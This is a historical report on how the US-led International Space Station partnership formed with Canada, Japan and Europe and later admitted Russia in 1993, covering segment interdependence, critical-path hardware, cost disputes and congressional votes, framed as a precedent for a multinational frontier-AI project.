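# The International Space Station partnership: a US-led programme opened to Russia, and what it can teach a shared AI project

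## The station, its partners and the AI question

The International Space Station is a research laboratory in low Earth orbit. Five space agencies run it: NASA for the United States, Roscosmos for Russia, the Canadian Space Agency, the Japanese agency JAXA and the European Space Agency (ESA). Assembly began in November 1998, and crews have lived aboard continuously since November 2000. The legal basis is an agreement that fifteen governments signed on 29 January 1998. The agreement treats the European governments as one partner and gives the United States the lead role in managing the station.

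The station orbits between 370 and 460 kilometres up at about 28,000 kilometres an hour, according to a guide for researchers (NASA, 2015). Its widest part is the truss, a girder that carries the main solar arrays and the radiators and measures 108.5 metres from end to end with the arrays extended. The crew live and work in the modules, sealed cylinders that run in a line across the middle of the truss.

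### Two segments

The partners call the Russian end of that line the Russian segment and the American end the US segment. Despite its name, the US segment also includes hardware the allies supplied: ESA's Columbus laboratory, Japan's Kibō laboratory and Canada's Canadarm2, a 17.6-metre robotic arm that put much of the station together. A Russian company built Zarya, the first module in orbit, and it sits in the Russian segment, but the United States paid for it.

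Each agency manages the hardware it provided, and control centres in Houston and Moscow command the US and Russian segments separately. But NASA's question-and-answer page *The International Space Station*, last updated in July 2024, explains that the segments cannot run independently and were not designed to be separated. Anyone trying to detach one would have to deal with many internal and external connections, software that depends on both sides, and the problem of steering each piece afterwards. NASA and Roscosmos do not train their crews to operate the other's segment without help on board, so a serious fault on the US side needs an American and one on the Russian side needs a Russian. NASA's relay satellites serve the entire station, while Russian ground stations and satellites add some less continuous coverage.

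### Five functions the station cannot do without

The station's electricity comes from sunlight. Each of the eight main US solar wings produces at most 31 kilowatts when new and about 26 after fifteen years, and batteries store some of that for the part of each orbit spent in the Earth's shadow. The first resident crew arrived before any of these wings were in place and relied on the smaller panels of Zarya and of Zvezda, the Russian service module, until a shuttle brought the first pair of US wings in December 2000. The US arrays now send power to the Russian segment, adding to what the Russian panels produce. NASA has also fitted newer roll-out arrays alongside the old wings and says they increase power by 30 percent.

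Life support mainly means making oxygen and removing the carbon dioxide that people breathe out. *Space Station* (1999), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office, listed life support for all the early modules among Zvezda's tasks. For some months the station had no other life support. The American laboratory module, Destiny, arrived in February 2001 with its own carbon dioxide remover, but a pump in it apparently failed when controllers switched it on. Harwood's *Space station gyros spin up in successful test* (2001) reported that NASA saw no great rush to fix it because the Russian unit, Vozdukh, was working, a spare had come up on the same shuttle, and the station held two weeks' worth of emergency chemical absorbent. Today each segment has its own equipment for both jobs. The designs differ, so a flaw in one need not stop the other, and together they support a larger crew than either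 could alone.

Attitude control keeps the station oriented so that the arrays catch the Sun, the radiators shed heat and the antennas point at their satellites. Until February 2001 a computer in Zvezda did this by firing small rockets, which used up propellant and jolted experiments that depend on near-weightlessness. Destiny brought the computers that NASA needed to start four control moment gyroscopes, which had sat idle on the station since the previous autumn. Each contains a 98-kilogram flywheel spinning 6,600 times a minute. When motors tilt the spinning wheel, the reaction turns the station, and the process runs on electricity. Harwood reported that in the first test, which lasted two orbits, the station used half a kilogram of propellant, about an eighth of what it had been using. The gyroscopes can absorb only so much angular momentum. When they reach that limit, Russian thrusters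 have to fire so that the gyroscopes can recover. The thrusters also take over during events such as dockings.

Reboost means firing engines to raise the orbit. Drag from the thin atmosphere at the station's height slows it, and without regular reboosts it would eventually fall. For most of the station's life, these have come mainly from Progress, an uncrewed Russian cargo ship that docks and then fires its own engines. In July 2024 NASA still described Russia as providing all the propulsion for reboost, apart from a "limited capability" on one American cargo ship, Northrop Grumman's Cygnus, which relied on the Russian segment to hold the station steady during the burn.

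That description is now out of date. A SpaceX Dragon cargo ship with extra engines in its trunk arrived in August 2025 and had raised the orbit five times by late December (NASA, 2025). According to *SpaceX's latest Dragon mission will breathe more fire at the space station*, a news story from that August, the kit can add about 9 metres per second to the speed of a 450-ton station. That is as much as one and a half Progress ships can add, or a quarter to a third of what the station needs in a year. In August 2026 a larger Cygnus fired its engine for almost 21 minutes and raised the lowest point of the orbit by 2.6 miles (about 4 kilometres), NASA announced. Progress ships still raise the orbit too. The Russian journalist Мамаев, in *МКС на орбите подняли на 1,6 км перед пересменкой экипажей*, described a burn in June 2026 that raised the average height by 1.6 kilometres, to 419, before a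 crew change.

Crew transport and rescue go together because everyone aboard must always have a seat home in a docked ship. The first residents, the American Bill Shepherd and the Russians Yuri Gidzenko and Sergei Krikalev, left Earth on 31 October 2000 in a Soyuz, the Russian crew capsule, which stayed docked as a lifeboat until the following May. The US space shuttle also carried crews, but it could stay in orbit for only a couple of weeks, so it could not serve as a lifeboat. For nine years after the last shuttle flight in 2011, Soyuz was the only way for crews to reach the station.

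There are now two crew ships, Soyuz and SpaceX's Crew Dragon, and both double as lifeboats. In June 2026, NASA's crew sheltered briefly in their Dragon while Russia dealt with new air leaks (Spaceflight Now, *NASA crew briefly shelters inside Dragon capsule as Russia addresses new space*, 2026). The agencies still mix their crews. Мамаев lists an American, Christopher Williams, with two Russians on the Soyuz that was about to return that summer, and another American, Anil Menon, on the next one. With mixed crews, there should still be someone aboard who can run each segment if either ship is out of service. NASA's inspector general warned that the United States relied on a single launch provider for both cargo and crew, and that NASA would depend on its foreign partners again if that provider's rocket were out of action (NASA OIG, 2024).

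The table sets the suppliers in November 2000, when the first crew moved in, beside those of 2026.

| Function | November 2000 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Russian-built panels on Zarya (which the US paid for) and Zvezda | Mainly US arrays, which also feed the Russian segment; Russian panels |
| Life support | Russia | Russia and the US, with separate systems |
| Attitude control | Russia (thrusters) | US gyroscopes day to day; Russian thrusters for dockings and when the gyroscopes reach their limit |
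| Reboost | Russia, with lifts from visiting US shuttles | Russia (Progress), with help from the US cargo ships Dragon and Cygnus |
| Crew transport and rescue | Russia (Soyuz) as ferry and lifeboat; the US shuttle as a ferry only | Russia (Soyuz) and the US (Crew Dragon), each as ferry and lifeboat |

### The critical path

Canada, Japan and Europe do not appear in the table, although they have spent heavily on the station. Unlike most of the Russian contributions, theirs are not on what project planners call the critical path, the set of elements without which the station cannot be built or kept running. An element can be off the critical path even if it is expensive and the most scientifically valuable thing aboard.

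Zvezda is the clearest example of an element on the path. Astronauts joined Zarya to Unity, the first American module, in December 1998, but the pair had no permanent living quarters. Zvezda was to supply them, along with life support, flight control and propulsion, and congressional auditors wrote in 1999 that permanent habitation could not begin without it. It arrived late, mostly because of Russian funding problems. Zak's *A timeline of ISS missions* dates its launch to 12 July 2000, and the first residents followed less than four months later. Until then people could only visit. By contrast, the station had been running for more than seven years when ESA's Columbus laboratory reached orbit in 2008. Europe lost research time because of the wait, but people could still live aboard. Canada's arm falls somewhere in between, since the builders could hardly have assembled the station without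 it, but the station does not need it from hour to hour to stay in orbit.

The Office of Technology Assessment (1995), which advised the US Congress on science and technology, saw the risk in this arrangement. It counted four Russian items on the station's critical path as then planned: the module that would guide and control the early station, the Progress ships for reboost, the lifeboats for the years before completion, and the resupply of fuel. In space science, the office found, NASA had kept Russian contributions off the critical path, so a Russian failure might spoil one project without affecting the rest. On the station, a failure "could risk the future of the program itself". The office also expected large benefits from Russian participation, including more electrical power, a crew of six instead of four, and a second set of rockets in case the shuttle stopped flying.

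The two countries' dependence on each other has changed since then. Russia is no longer the only source of lifeboats, and American ships can do some of the reboosting, but the station has also come to depend on US gyroscopes and power that did not exist when the first crew arrived. Dmitry Bakanov, the head of Roscosmos, said it had agreed with NASA to keep operating the station until 2030, according to *俄“进步”号飞船和美国USDV航天器将共同引导国际空间站降轨* (2026), a report from the Russian state news agency Sputnik. A Roscosmos representative told Sputnik that two Progress ships and an American vehicle, which SpaceX is building, will bring the station down together in a descent that is due to begin in 2028 and take about two years.

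### The question for advanced AI

People who plan for advanced AI are interested in how the station gained its members. According to NASA, President Reagan approved an American space station in 1984, and Canada, Japan and many European countries soon began to take part. In 1993, with the design in trouble and under revision, the United States invited Russia to join. It had spent three decades trying to beat Russia's predecessor, the Soviet Union, in space. Planners ask whether a country that is ahead in AI could likewise open its national project to others, including a rival, and keep it working.

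In this report, frontier AI means the most capable AI systems at a given time. Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them has a copy of the model. Compute is the specialised chips, and the computing time on them, that developers use to train and run AI models. A shared AI project is one in which several governments together sponsor and oversee the development of frontier AI.

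The station is one of several precedents cited in discussions of a shared AI project. Others include CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva that European governments founded in 1954, and the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. The station differs from these because one country led it from the beginning and brought in a former adversary after work had begun. How far that experience applies to AI depends on what happened at each stage, starting with the partnership before Russia joined.

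## Space Station Freedom, a partnership of allies, 1984–1993

On 25 January 1984, in his State of the Union address, President Reagan directed NASA to build a permanently crewed space station within a decade and said NASA would invite other countries to take part. The agreement that followed describes this as an offer to "friends and allies of the United States". Canada, Japan and most of the European countries in ESA accepted. The station, which Reagan named Freedom in 1988, was never launched, but NASA reused much of its design in the International Space Station, and the allies remained partners. They had been planning, negotiating and paying for nine years when the United States turned to Russia in 1993.

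### The invitation

NASA had been talking to the allies since January 1982, when its head of international affairs, Kenneth Pedersen, called their space agencies together and offered them a part in the planning from the start. In Washington, NASA's leaders played down these talks. According to *Together in Orbit* (Logsdon 1998), a history that draws on NASA's files and on interviews, officials in the Pentagon and the State Department feared that American technology would leak abroad. The Pentagon had already blocked the export licences that American firms needed to exchange even general information about a station with European companies.

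The model that NASA made for the decisive White House meeting on 1 December 1983 had no foreign parts. Reagan approved the station a few days later, and the question of partners did not come up. On 18 January a handful of senior officials decided that Reagan's speech a week later should invite foreign partners. Nobody wrote a formal assessment of the risks.

NASA's head, James Beggs, thought a station would keep the United States in the lead in space, and that countries that put money into it would have less to spend on competing. NASA also expected foreign partners to make the project easier to defend in Congress. In an April 1984 letter, included in NASA's document collection *The Development of International Space Cooperation*, Beggs told a British minister that the station would demonstrate "Free World unity" and that the American part would cost $8 billion. That money would pay for a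 complete working station, and whatever the allies built would make it bigger. NASA had adopted this approach in 1981, when its planners agreed to proceed as if the United States would build everything, while leaving room for others. That helps explain why the European and Japanese laboratories ended up off the critical path.

### Why the allies accepted

European officials remembered their last big project with NASA. In the early 1970s NASA had encouraged Europe to study several contributions to the space shuttle, then withdrew all but one, a laboratory to ride in the shuttle's cargo bay. Europe built the laboratory, called Spacelab, and handed it over. Spacelab cost almost $1 billion instead of the expected $250 million. NASA had promised to buy at least one more, and it bought only one, for $128 million. By the early 1980s ESA could not afford to fly the laboratory it had developed. Logsdon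 writes that some senior European officials later called themselves "stupid" for accepting such terms.

By 1984 Europe had its own successful rocket, Ariane, and more confidence. France wanted European astronauts to reach orbit on a European spaceplane, Hermes, while Germany and Italy preferred to work with the Americans. In January 1985 ESA's ministers compromised by funding a bigger Ariane and a programme called Columbus, which would supply Europe's part of the station. They put off a decision on Hermes.

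Japan had taken so long to answer a 1969 American offer that the offer lapsed, and its space officials were determined not to miss another. They also wanted experience with crewed flight, robotics and large structures. Canada had given up on having its own launcher, so it could be active in space only with partners. Its officials at first ranked the station below two satellites that Canadians needed more. They moved the station up after the shuttle's test vehicle visited Canada in 1983 and drew great public interest.

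Beggs was asking each partner for the equivalent of 10 to 20 percent of its space budget over a decade. One observer whom Logsdon quotes warned that a European contribution of any size would use up the funds for a similar European station. The allies would then depend on the American station whatever the terms, so the terms mattered a great deal to them.

### Control and military use

Europe accepted in January 1985, with conditions, followed by Canada in March and Japan in April. The partners quickly signed agreements for the preliminary design work because they left the hard questions for later. The next round of talks, which Logsdon calls "highly contentious", lasted until 1988 and nearly failed several times.

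The allies wanted a real say in how the station would run and limits on what the American military could do aboard. The American position on military use changed during the talks. In his 1984 letter, Beggs had assured the allies that the Pentagon had reviewed its needs and found no use for a crewed station. He said that military users could pay to use it like anyone else, and that everything done aboard would be peaceful and "non-aggressive". Then, in December 1986, the Pentagon decided that it might want the station for research on Reagan's missile defence programme, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. May Use Space Station for 'Star Wars'*.

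The following April, Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger told the Secretary of State that the United States should be ready to drop its partners if they insisted on barring military work or on an equal say. "We must be prepared to go forward alone", he wrote in a letter that a House subcommittee released. The Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1987) reported that ESA then planned to spend $2 billion, Japan $1 billion and Canada $800 million.

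The Pentagon backed down on its demands within weeks, but the United States kept its reading of "peaceful purposes". Under the space policy that Reagan approved in early 1988, the phrase allowed for activities in pursuit of national security goals, as NASA's copy of the directive shows. The final agreement let each partner judge whether a proposed use of its own modules was peaceful. Europe and Japan could therefore keep military research out of their laboratories, but not out of the American one.

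### What they signed in 1988

On 29 September 1988 the United States, Canada, Japan and nine European countries signed an intergovernmental agreement that set out the principles of the partnership. The station's price was by then $23 billion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S., 11 Nations Sign Pact for Space Station*. Under the agreement, NASA and its counterpart in each partner signed a memorandum of understanding that contained the working rules. The table compares NASA's memorandum with ESA to the conditions that European ministers had set in 1985.

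| ESA's condition, January 1985 | Result, September 1988 |
|---|---|
| Responsibility for identifiable parts of the station | ESA manages its own laboratory within NASA's overall direction, and runs two separate spacecraft itself |
| Access to all parts, on terms as good as the most favoured user's | 12.8 percent of shared resources and just over half the room in ESA's own laboratory, but no reserved room in the American one |
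| A satisfactory share of operating costs | The same 12.8 percent of common costs |
| Possible use of European transport | A right to reach the station with Ariane and Hermes, if ESA makes them compatible |
| Identical commitments from both sides | Each side's duties depend on the availability of funds |

The 12.8 percent comes from a formula. The partners first set aside what the station needed to keep running, then divided the remaining power, crew time and servicing capacity. They gave NASA 20 percent for its external equipment and Canada 3 percent for its robotics. They split the other 77 percent equally among the American, European and Japanese laboratories, about 25.7 percent each. Europe and Japan each kept half of their laboratory's share and gave NASA the rest. NASA therefore had about 71.3 percent, Europe and Japan 12.8 percent each, and Canada 3 percent.

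A board chaired by NASA, with one member from each partner, would oversee the station's operation. Its members were to decide by consensus. If they could not agree in time, the chair could decide alone, but could not take away rights written into the memorandum, such as the 12.8 percent.

A separate board, which NASA also chaired, controlled the design. ESA could appeal against its rulings to a committee that the two agencies chaired jointly. While an appeal was pending, ESA did not have to apply the ruling to its own hardware, but NASA could go ahead with the American parts. This protected ESA well against interference with its laboratory, but much less against changes to the station the laboratory would be attached to.

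### Redesigns and rising costs

Between 1984 and 1993, Space Station Freedom went through seven major redesigns and lost capacity each time. NASA's first full cost assessment, in 1987, put the station at $14.5 billion. After an uproar in Congress, NASA settled for a smaller first phase at $12.2 billion. By late 1989, Congress had cut the year's request from $2.05 billion to $1.75 billion and engineers were finding the design 23 percent overweight and too complicated to assemble, so NASA trimmed it again. A year later, Congress cut the next request from $2.5 billion to $1.9 billion and demanded another redesign, which NASA presented in March 1991.

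The allies' shares were percentages of whatever the United States ended up building. In 1988 NASA committed to providing living quarters for up to eight people, and ESA's share of the crew was about one place in eight. The later design had a crew of four, so the same percentage gave ESA about half a place. The 1988 memorandum scheduled the first launch for January 1994 and a permanent crew from October 1995. The 1991 plan delayed these dates to March 1995 and June 1997.

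NASA had promised to notify and consult its partners promptly if funding problems arose. But Congress set the budget, and by the time NASA began redesigning the station to fit a new figure, the allies could discuss little except how to adapt. In July 1989 Lord Kennet asked the British government where the station and the agreement stood "in the light of the United States budget". The minister, Lord Trefgarne, replied that many countries were doing solid preparatory work while they waited to ratify the agreement (Hansard, 1989).

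The published cost figures are hard to compare because some cover only development, others include assembly or the first years of operation, and they use dollars of different years. Even so, the estimate rose steeply, from $8 billion to more than $30 billion for putting the station into operation by August 1992, according to the Los Angeles Times (1992). In that summer's House debate, David Obey, a Democrat from Wisconsin, called the station "a flying pork machine" that survived because NASA had spread its contracts over most congressional districts. Mary Rose Oakar, an Ohio Democrat who defended the station, warned that Japan and France, both partners in the project, were waiting to take over another American industry.

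In 1992 the House kept the station's funding in its bill, and in September the Senate rejected a $1.6 billion cut by 63 votes to 34 (Voteview, *102nd Congress > Senate > Vote 474*, 1992).

### The vote of June 1993

President Clinton, who took office in January 1993, wanted a cheaper station. NASA brought him three options, all of which exceeded his cost goals. He chose a design called Alpha that kept about three quarters of Freedom's hardware designs.

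On 23 June the House voted on an amendment by Tim Roemer, an Indiana Democrat, to end the programme. It would have cut $12.7 billion over seven years and provided $825 million to close it down (Vote Smart, *Space Station Termination Amendment*). The amendment failed by 215 votes to 216. George Brown, who chaired the House science committee and supported the station, told the Los Angeles Times (1993) that he had expected to win by nearly 20 votes. The newspaper attributed the narrow margin to pressure to cut the budget and to the arrival of more than 100 new members who had never voted on the station.

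If one member had switched sides, the amendment would have passed. That alone would not have cancelled the station, because the Senate had been more supportive and the House had yet to vote on the bill that would provide the year's funding. But cancellation was a real danger. In the same week the House voted 280 to 150 to end the Superconducting Super Collider, a giant particle accelerator under construction in Texas (AIP, *House Votes Against SSC and For Space Station*, 1993), and Congress cancelled it for good that October.

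The station did better on 28 June, when the House voted 220 to 196 against a second attempt to end it. Some of that support was conditional. Louis Stokes, who chaired the subcommittee responsible for NASA's budget, said he would back the station only if NASA immediately made the management changes an outside panel had recommended. His remarks are in the American Institute of Physics digest *Excerpts from House Debate on Space Station Appropriations* (1993).

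NASA is usually said to have spent about $11 billion on Freedom before the project was recast. Figures from the time are close to this but differ. The Los Angeles Times' *House of Representatives*, a voting record from June 1993, gives about $9 billion appropriated by then. A year later, opponents cited $11.4 billion and complained that nothing was under construction (Los Angeles Times, *Funding for Space Station Survives House Vote*, 1994).

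The allies had no vote in this. If Roemer's side had won, Europe, Japan and Canada would have been left with hardware designed for a station that no longer existed. They would have had little ground for complaint, because the memorandum that protected their shares also made every American obligation subject to the money Congress chose to provide.

In June 1994 the House rejected another attempt to end the station, by 278 votes to 155. AIP (1994) credited the redesign, the cost-cutting and a new cooperative agreement with Russia, as well as heavy lobbying by NASA and the White House. It did not list the commitments that the allies had made in 1988.

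## The invitation to Russia in 1993

The offer that Russia accepted in December 1993 grew out of a much smaller agreement on civil space cooperation, which Presidents George Bush and Boris Yeltsin signed on 17 June 1992. The five-year agreement listed joint missions on the American shuttle and on Mir, the station that Russia had inherited from the Soviet Union. Each side would spend only what funds it had available, and either could leave on six months' notice. The Office of Technology Assessment's *U.S.-Russian Cooperation in Space* (1995) reprints the text. In October 1992 the two space agencies agreed on the first flights, in which a Russian would join a shuttle crew for a week and an American would spend three months on Mir. Yuri Koptev, head of the new Russian Space Agency, called this "quite natural" now that the political confrontation had ended, according to The Moscow Times' *U.S.-Russia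 Space Trips Planned*.

None of this involved Space Station Freedom until March 1993, when President Clinton ordered NASA to redesign the station and to consider using Russian hardware and bringing Russia into the partnership. Clinton and Yeltsin met in Vancouver in early April and set up a joint commission on energy and space under Vice President Al Gore and Prime Minister Viktor Chernomyrdin. In June an advisory committee on the redesign also recommended working with Russia. Russian engineers arrived in Washington around 1 August and had a month to work out with NASA how to combine the two programmes.

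On 2 September Gore and Chernomyrdin issued a joint statement on space cooperation that set out three phases. Shuttles would first fly to Mir. The two countries would then join Russian and American modules into a small station that crews could visit. In the third phase the other partners would add their parts. NASA and the Russian agency finished a detailed plan by 1 November. On 6 December the United States, Canada, Japan and the European governments jointly invited Russia to become a partner. Gore was in Moscow ten days later to sign further agreements. The preamble to the 1998 station agreement, published on the Dutch government site Overheid.nl (1998), dates Russia's formal acceptance to 17 December.

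Russia went through a political crisis in the meantime. Yeltsin dissolved the parliament on 21 September, and two weeks later used the army against deputies who resisted. A new parliament was elected on 12 December, four days before the Moscow signing. Deseret News' *U.S., Moscow Forge Space Partnership* (1993) reported that both sides insisted political uncertainty would not deter them. AIP's *Agreement on U.S.-Russian Space Cooperation Signed* (1993) said the election results made friendly collaboration with the West "all the more timely and important".

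### What the United States wanted

Clinton told NASA to consider involving Russia three months before the House of Representatives came within one vote of ending the station in June 1993, so the invitation was not simply an attempt to save the station. The close vote did make Russia more useful as an argument, however. At the White House's *Background Briefing by Senior Administration Official* (1993), held on the day of the Gore–Chernomyrdin statement, a reporter asked whether the administration had needed the deal to win over opponents in Congress. The official answered that quite a few members were enthusiastic about the Russians, that others felt differently, and that the effect was not consistent across Congress. The House had voted to keep the station by a margin of 24 five days after the close vote, before there was any deal, and by June 1994 the margin was 123. Observers gave the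 agreement with Russia as one of several reasons for the wider margin, but nobody knows how many votes it changed.

The administration also promised a station that would fly sooner and cost less. Gore had said that morning that he hoped to launch it four years earlier than planned. At the briefing, the official did not remember the original date and referred the question to NASA. The gain in NASA's November plan was much smaller. Assembly would start in December 1997 and finish in June 2002, which was nine months and 15 months earlier, respectively, than under Alpha, the design Clinton had chosen in June. The claimed saving was about $2 billion, and Congress's auditors soon checked it.

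Another aim was to keep Russian rocket engineers at home. In December 1992 the Russian authorities stopped more than 50 rocket scientists at Moscow's Sheremetyevo airport. North Korea had recruited them by promising much higher salaries, according to the Office of Technology Assessment. The Russian space workforce shrank by about a third in three years, and Energia, one of the largest space companies, cut its hiring of young people from 2,000 a year to 200. NASA planned to spend nearly $650 million on Russian space goods and services between 1994 and 1997, by far the largest transfer of American public money to Russia in that period.

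There is good evidence that this was a real motive, but less evidence that the money reached the right people. Most or all of it would go to companies that worked on spaceflight rather than on ballistic missiles. That reassured Americans who disliked paying the industry that had armed the Soviet Union, but it also meant that many of the engineers a foreign missile programme would most want were probably not being paid by NASA. The office also noted that anyone could move freely from Russia to a neighbouring former Soviet republic and travel on from there unobserved. Whether the payments preserved Russia's abilities in space is a separate matter, which unfolded over decades.

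### The engines for India

The fourth American motive concerned a contract inherited from the Soviet Union. Glavkosmos, the Soviet space export company, had agreed to supply India's space agency, ISRO, with cryogenic rocket engines and the technology to make them. These engines burn liquid hydrogen and liquid oxygen, which must be kept extremely cold. India wanted them for the upper stage of a rocket that would launch satellites into high orbits.

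The United States objected under the Missile Technology Control Regime, which it had set up with other Western industrial countries in 1987. Members agreed, as a rule, not to export missiles able to carry 500 kilograms more than 300 kilometres, or the technology to build them. In a May 1992 statement archived by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), the US government said that all the members considered the Indian deal a breach of the guidelines. It then imposed two-year sanctions on Glavkosmos and ISRO, which barred them from receiving licensed American exports, selling to the United States and winning American government contracts (FAS).

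Russia and India denied that the deal broke any rule, and they had a case. Cryogenic engines take a long time to prepare for launch, which makes them poor weapons, and no country had put one on a missile, as The Week's *The Indo-Soviet cryogenic engine deal and MTCR* (2026) points out. The United States worried mainly about the know-how, because some of what Indian engineers would learn about building the engines could also help with long-range missiles.

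The dispute delayed the station talks. The two governments postponed Chernomyrdin's June 1993 visit to Washington because, the White House official later said, both needed more time, chiefly on the missile agreements. They reached an understanding over the summer, and on 2 September Russia signed a memorandum accepting the regime's rules. The official put the memorandum "at the head of the list" of what the two sides signed that day, above the station. The US Information Agency, which reported American policy to foreign audiences, also led with it (Pitts (1993), in *Agreements with Russia on MTCR, Space, Energy Discussed*). The administration had made missile export controls a condition of cooperation in space, according to a New York Times story of 3 September preserved in a blog post, Star Trek Report's *U.S. and Russians Join in New Plan for Space Station* (2011).

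In return, Russia got a new trade agreement the same day, which let it sell up to eight commercial launches by the end of 2000 at prices no more than 7.5 percent below the lowest Western bid. The United States had been able to keep Russian rockets out of the commercial launch market because every Western communications satellite contained American parts, which needed an export licence.

Russia suspended the Indian contract in October 1993. It later agreed to sell India only the engines, first four and then three more, according to The Moscow Times' *Rocket Engines to India*. The same story reported an earlier claim by Indian space scientists that they already had the drawings. The Takshashila Institution's *India Russia Space Cooperation* records that India flew the Russian engines on the first version of its heavy launcher. So the promise stopped the official transfer of technology, though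 some of the know-how may have leaked before it took effect. In December 2025 the head of Roscosmos was again discussing engine sales to India, this time with local production, but had no contract to announce (The Moscow Times' *Roscosmos Exploring Rocket Engine Sales to India* (2025)).

### Why Russia accepted

Russia's space station Mir had been in orbit since February 1986, and Russia planned to replace it with Mir-2. The hull of Mir-2's core module had been finished in 1985, but Russia had no realistic prospect of paying for the rest. In 1994 the Russian Space Agency reportedly received about a quarter of the money it had requested and half of what the government had allocated to it. Joining the American project gave Russia a use for the core module, which flew in 2000 as Zvezda. The partnership also brought in American money, starting with $100 million a year for four years, mostly for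 the flights to Mir.

Russia's status in the programme mattered too. Alpha already depended on hardware that NASA intended to buy from Russia: a space tug to steer and propel the early station, Soyuz capsules as lifeboats and docking systems for the shuttle. As a partner, Russia would instead provide a service module, three research modules and its own solar arrays, and have a claim on the station's resources. In Montreal that November, Koptev told the other agencies' heads that Russia firmly wished to be a partner and accepted the obligations that came with it, according to ESA's *Joint statement Space Station Heads of Agencies meeting* (1993). Russians as well as American senators had attacked the merged station before Russia joined it, according to Down To Earth's *Russia's role raises hopes and fears* (1993).

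### What Russia brought

Russia had more experience than any other country of keeping people in space. The Soviet Union had run six Salyut stations before Mir, while the United States had not kept a crew in orbit for months at a time since its Skylab station in the mid-1970s. Vladimir Titov, one of the cosmonauts training to fly on the shuttle, had spent 366 days in orbit. Russia's Soyuz capsules could stay docked for half a year, its cargo ships could refuel a station, and neither needed the shuttle.

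The biggest gain for research was crew time. NASA expected two of Alpha's four crew members to be busy running the station. With the Russian service module, the crew could grow to six, and four of them could do research. Electrical power for experiments would rise from 42 to 73 kilowatts, but NASA estimated that Russia would take 27 of the additional 31 kilowatts, leaving 4 for the existing partners (GAO).

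Russia had a much weaker record with new hardware than with spacecraft it built in series. Two laboratory modules for Mir, Spektr and Priroda, had been due in the late 1980s and were still on the ground in early 1995. The service module and the tug for the new station were both new hardware to some degree.

### A different orbit

To use Russian rockets, the partners had to change the station's planned orbit. Alpha was to orbit at an inclination of 28.8 degrees, so it would never have passed further than 28.8 degrees north or south of the equator. That suited the shuttle, since Cape Canaveral lies at about that latitude and a launch due east from there gets the most help from the Earth's rotation. Russia launches its crews from Baikonur in Kazakhstan, at about 46 degrees north, and a rocket cannot fly directly into an orbit whose inclination is lower than the latitude of its launch site. The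 partners chose 51.6 degrees, the inclination of Mir.

The new orbit reduced the shuttle's payload by about 13,000 pounds (5,900 kilograms) per flight, roughly a third of what it could have carried to Alpha. The daily launch window shrank from 50 minutes to 5. NASA planned to recover the lost capacity with a lighter fuel tank and other changes, but it had intended to build that tank for Alpha anyway. Even with all the changes, the shuttle would carry less to the new orbit than it could have carried to the old one, and assembly would take two more flights. In June 1994 NASA found it had underestimated the shuttle's needs by about another 1,200 pounds.

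The main reason for the higher inclination was to let Russian rockets reach the station. It also took the station over far more of the Earth's land, which is useful for Earth observation, though GAO found only one American instrument that was a candidate to take advantage of this. The change was practically irreversible, because shifting a station's orbit by more than 20 degrees would take an enormous amount of fuel. The shuttle could carry less to the higher orbit, and that would remain true whatever happened to the partnership.

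### The $2 billion saving

In November 1993 NASA said that bringing in Russia would cut the cost of finishing the station from $19.4 billion to $17.4 billion. Both figures counted costs from 1994 onward and left out about $10 billion already spent. Senator William Cohen, a Republican from Maine, asked GAO to check the saving. GAO's first report, in June 1994, traced how NASA had calculated it. The second, at the end of July, recalculated it using newer estimates and counting only the changes that Russia's involvement had caused.

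| Change in cost, billions of dollars | NASA's estimate | GAO, July 1994 |
|---|---|---|
| Finishing assembly 15 months earlier | −1.6 | No saving due to Russia |
| Space tug | −0.6 | −0.3 |
| Lifeboats | −0.5 | None |
| Other reductions | −0.6 | −0.2 |
| Cuts NASA had still to find | −0.6 | Unrelated to Russia |
| Added costs | +1.9 | +0.9 |
| **Station budget, net** | **−2.0** | **+0.4** |
| Elsewhere in NASA's budget | Not counted | At least +1.4 |

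The largest item arose partly because NASA counted costs only up to the end of assembly. If assembly ended in June 2002 instead of September 2003, 15 months of running costs would drop out of the total, although NASA would still have to pay them. Finishing early also required spending faster, and the administration had capped the station at $2.1 billion a year. NASA had expected to stay under the cap by using Russian hardware to save money. GAO found no net savings of that kind, so it did not credit Russia with the earlier finish.

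The expected savings on hardware shrank quickly. For example, NASA had expected Russia to provide Soyuz capsules as lifeboats, sparing NASA the cost of buying them. By July Russia had agreed to provide them only until assembly was complete, after which NASA would need a lifeboat of its own.

GAO then added costs that NASA had put in other parts of its budget: $400 million for the contract with the Russian agency, $746 million for the two extra shuttle flights, at least $185 million for making the shuttle more powerful, and smaller sums for equipping a second shuttle to dock with Mir and coping with the short launch period. NASA objected to counting any of these. It had a fair point about the flights, which GAO priced at an average of $373 million each. NASA put the cost of one more flight at about $40 million, for fuel and other consumables. At NASA's price, the costs outside the station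 budget fall to about $0.7 billion, but Russian participation still adds more than $1 billion overall, instead of saving $2 billion.

NASA still believed that it could build the station for $17.4 billion by finding savings that had little to do with Russia. GAO did not consider the foreign policy benefits, and it agreed that the station would be more capable. By GAO's figures, the United States was paying more for a better station and for the political gains of including Russia. This was a defensible bargain, but the administration had presented it as a way to save money. The House had already held its 1994 vote when GAO's report came out in July.

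### The allies learn late

NASA had involved its allies in the 1993 redesign, but that process did not provide for Russia to join. The Office of Technology Assessment found that the United States negotiated with Moscow on its own and told Canada, Europe and Japan only on the eve of the September meeting. At the White House briefing, officials described close consultation with these allies as something for the months ahead.

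In October Clinton wrote to the allied leaders to ask for their support. Bypassing their space agencies increased the resentment, though the office doubted that the agencies would have agreed by December without this appeal. On 16 October the partner governments met in Paris, considered the American proposal, and asked their agencies to develop a joint plan for Russian involvement (ESA's *Joint statement on potential Russian involvement in the Space Station* (1993)). NASA and the Russians completed their own plan two weeks later. It was already written when the allied agencies first met Russia as a group on 7 November, and they thanked NASA and the Russians for the information.

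The allies did get an important assurance. The White House's *Joint Statement of the Space Station Partnership* (1993), which announced the invitation, provided that the larger partnership would operate consistently with the 1988 agreement. At least on paper, Russia was joining the allies' arrangement rather than the allies joining a new Russian-American one. Formal talks on amending the 1988 agreement began in the spring of 1994. That June, an interim agreement gave the Russian agency a place in the station's management while the talks continued (JAXA's *Joint Statement on Space Station Cooperation* (1994)).

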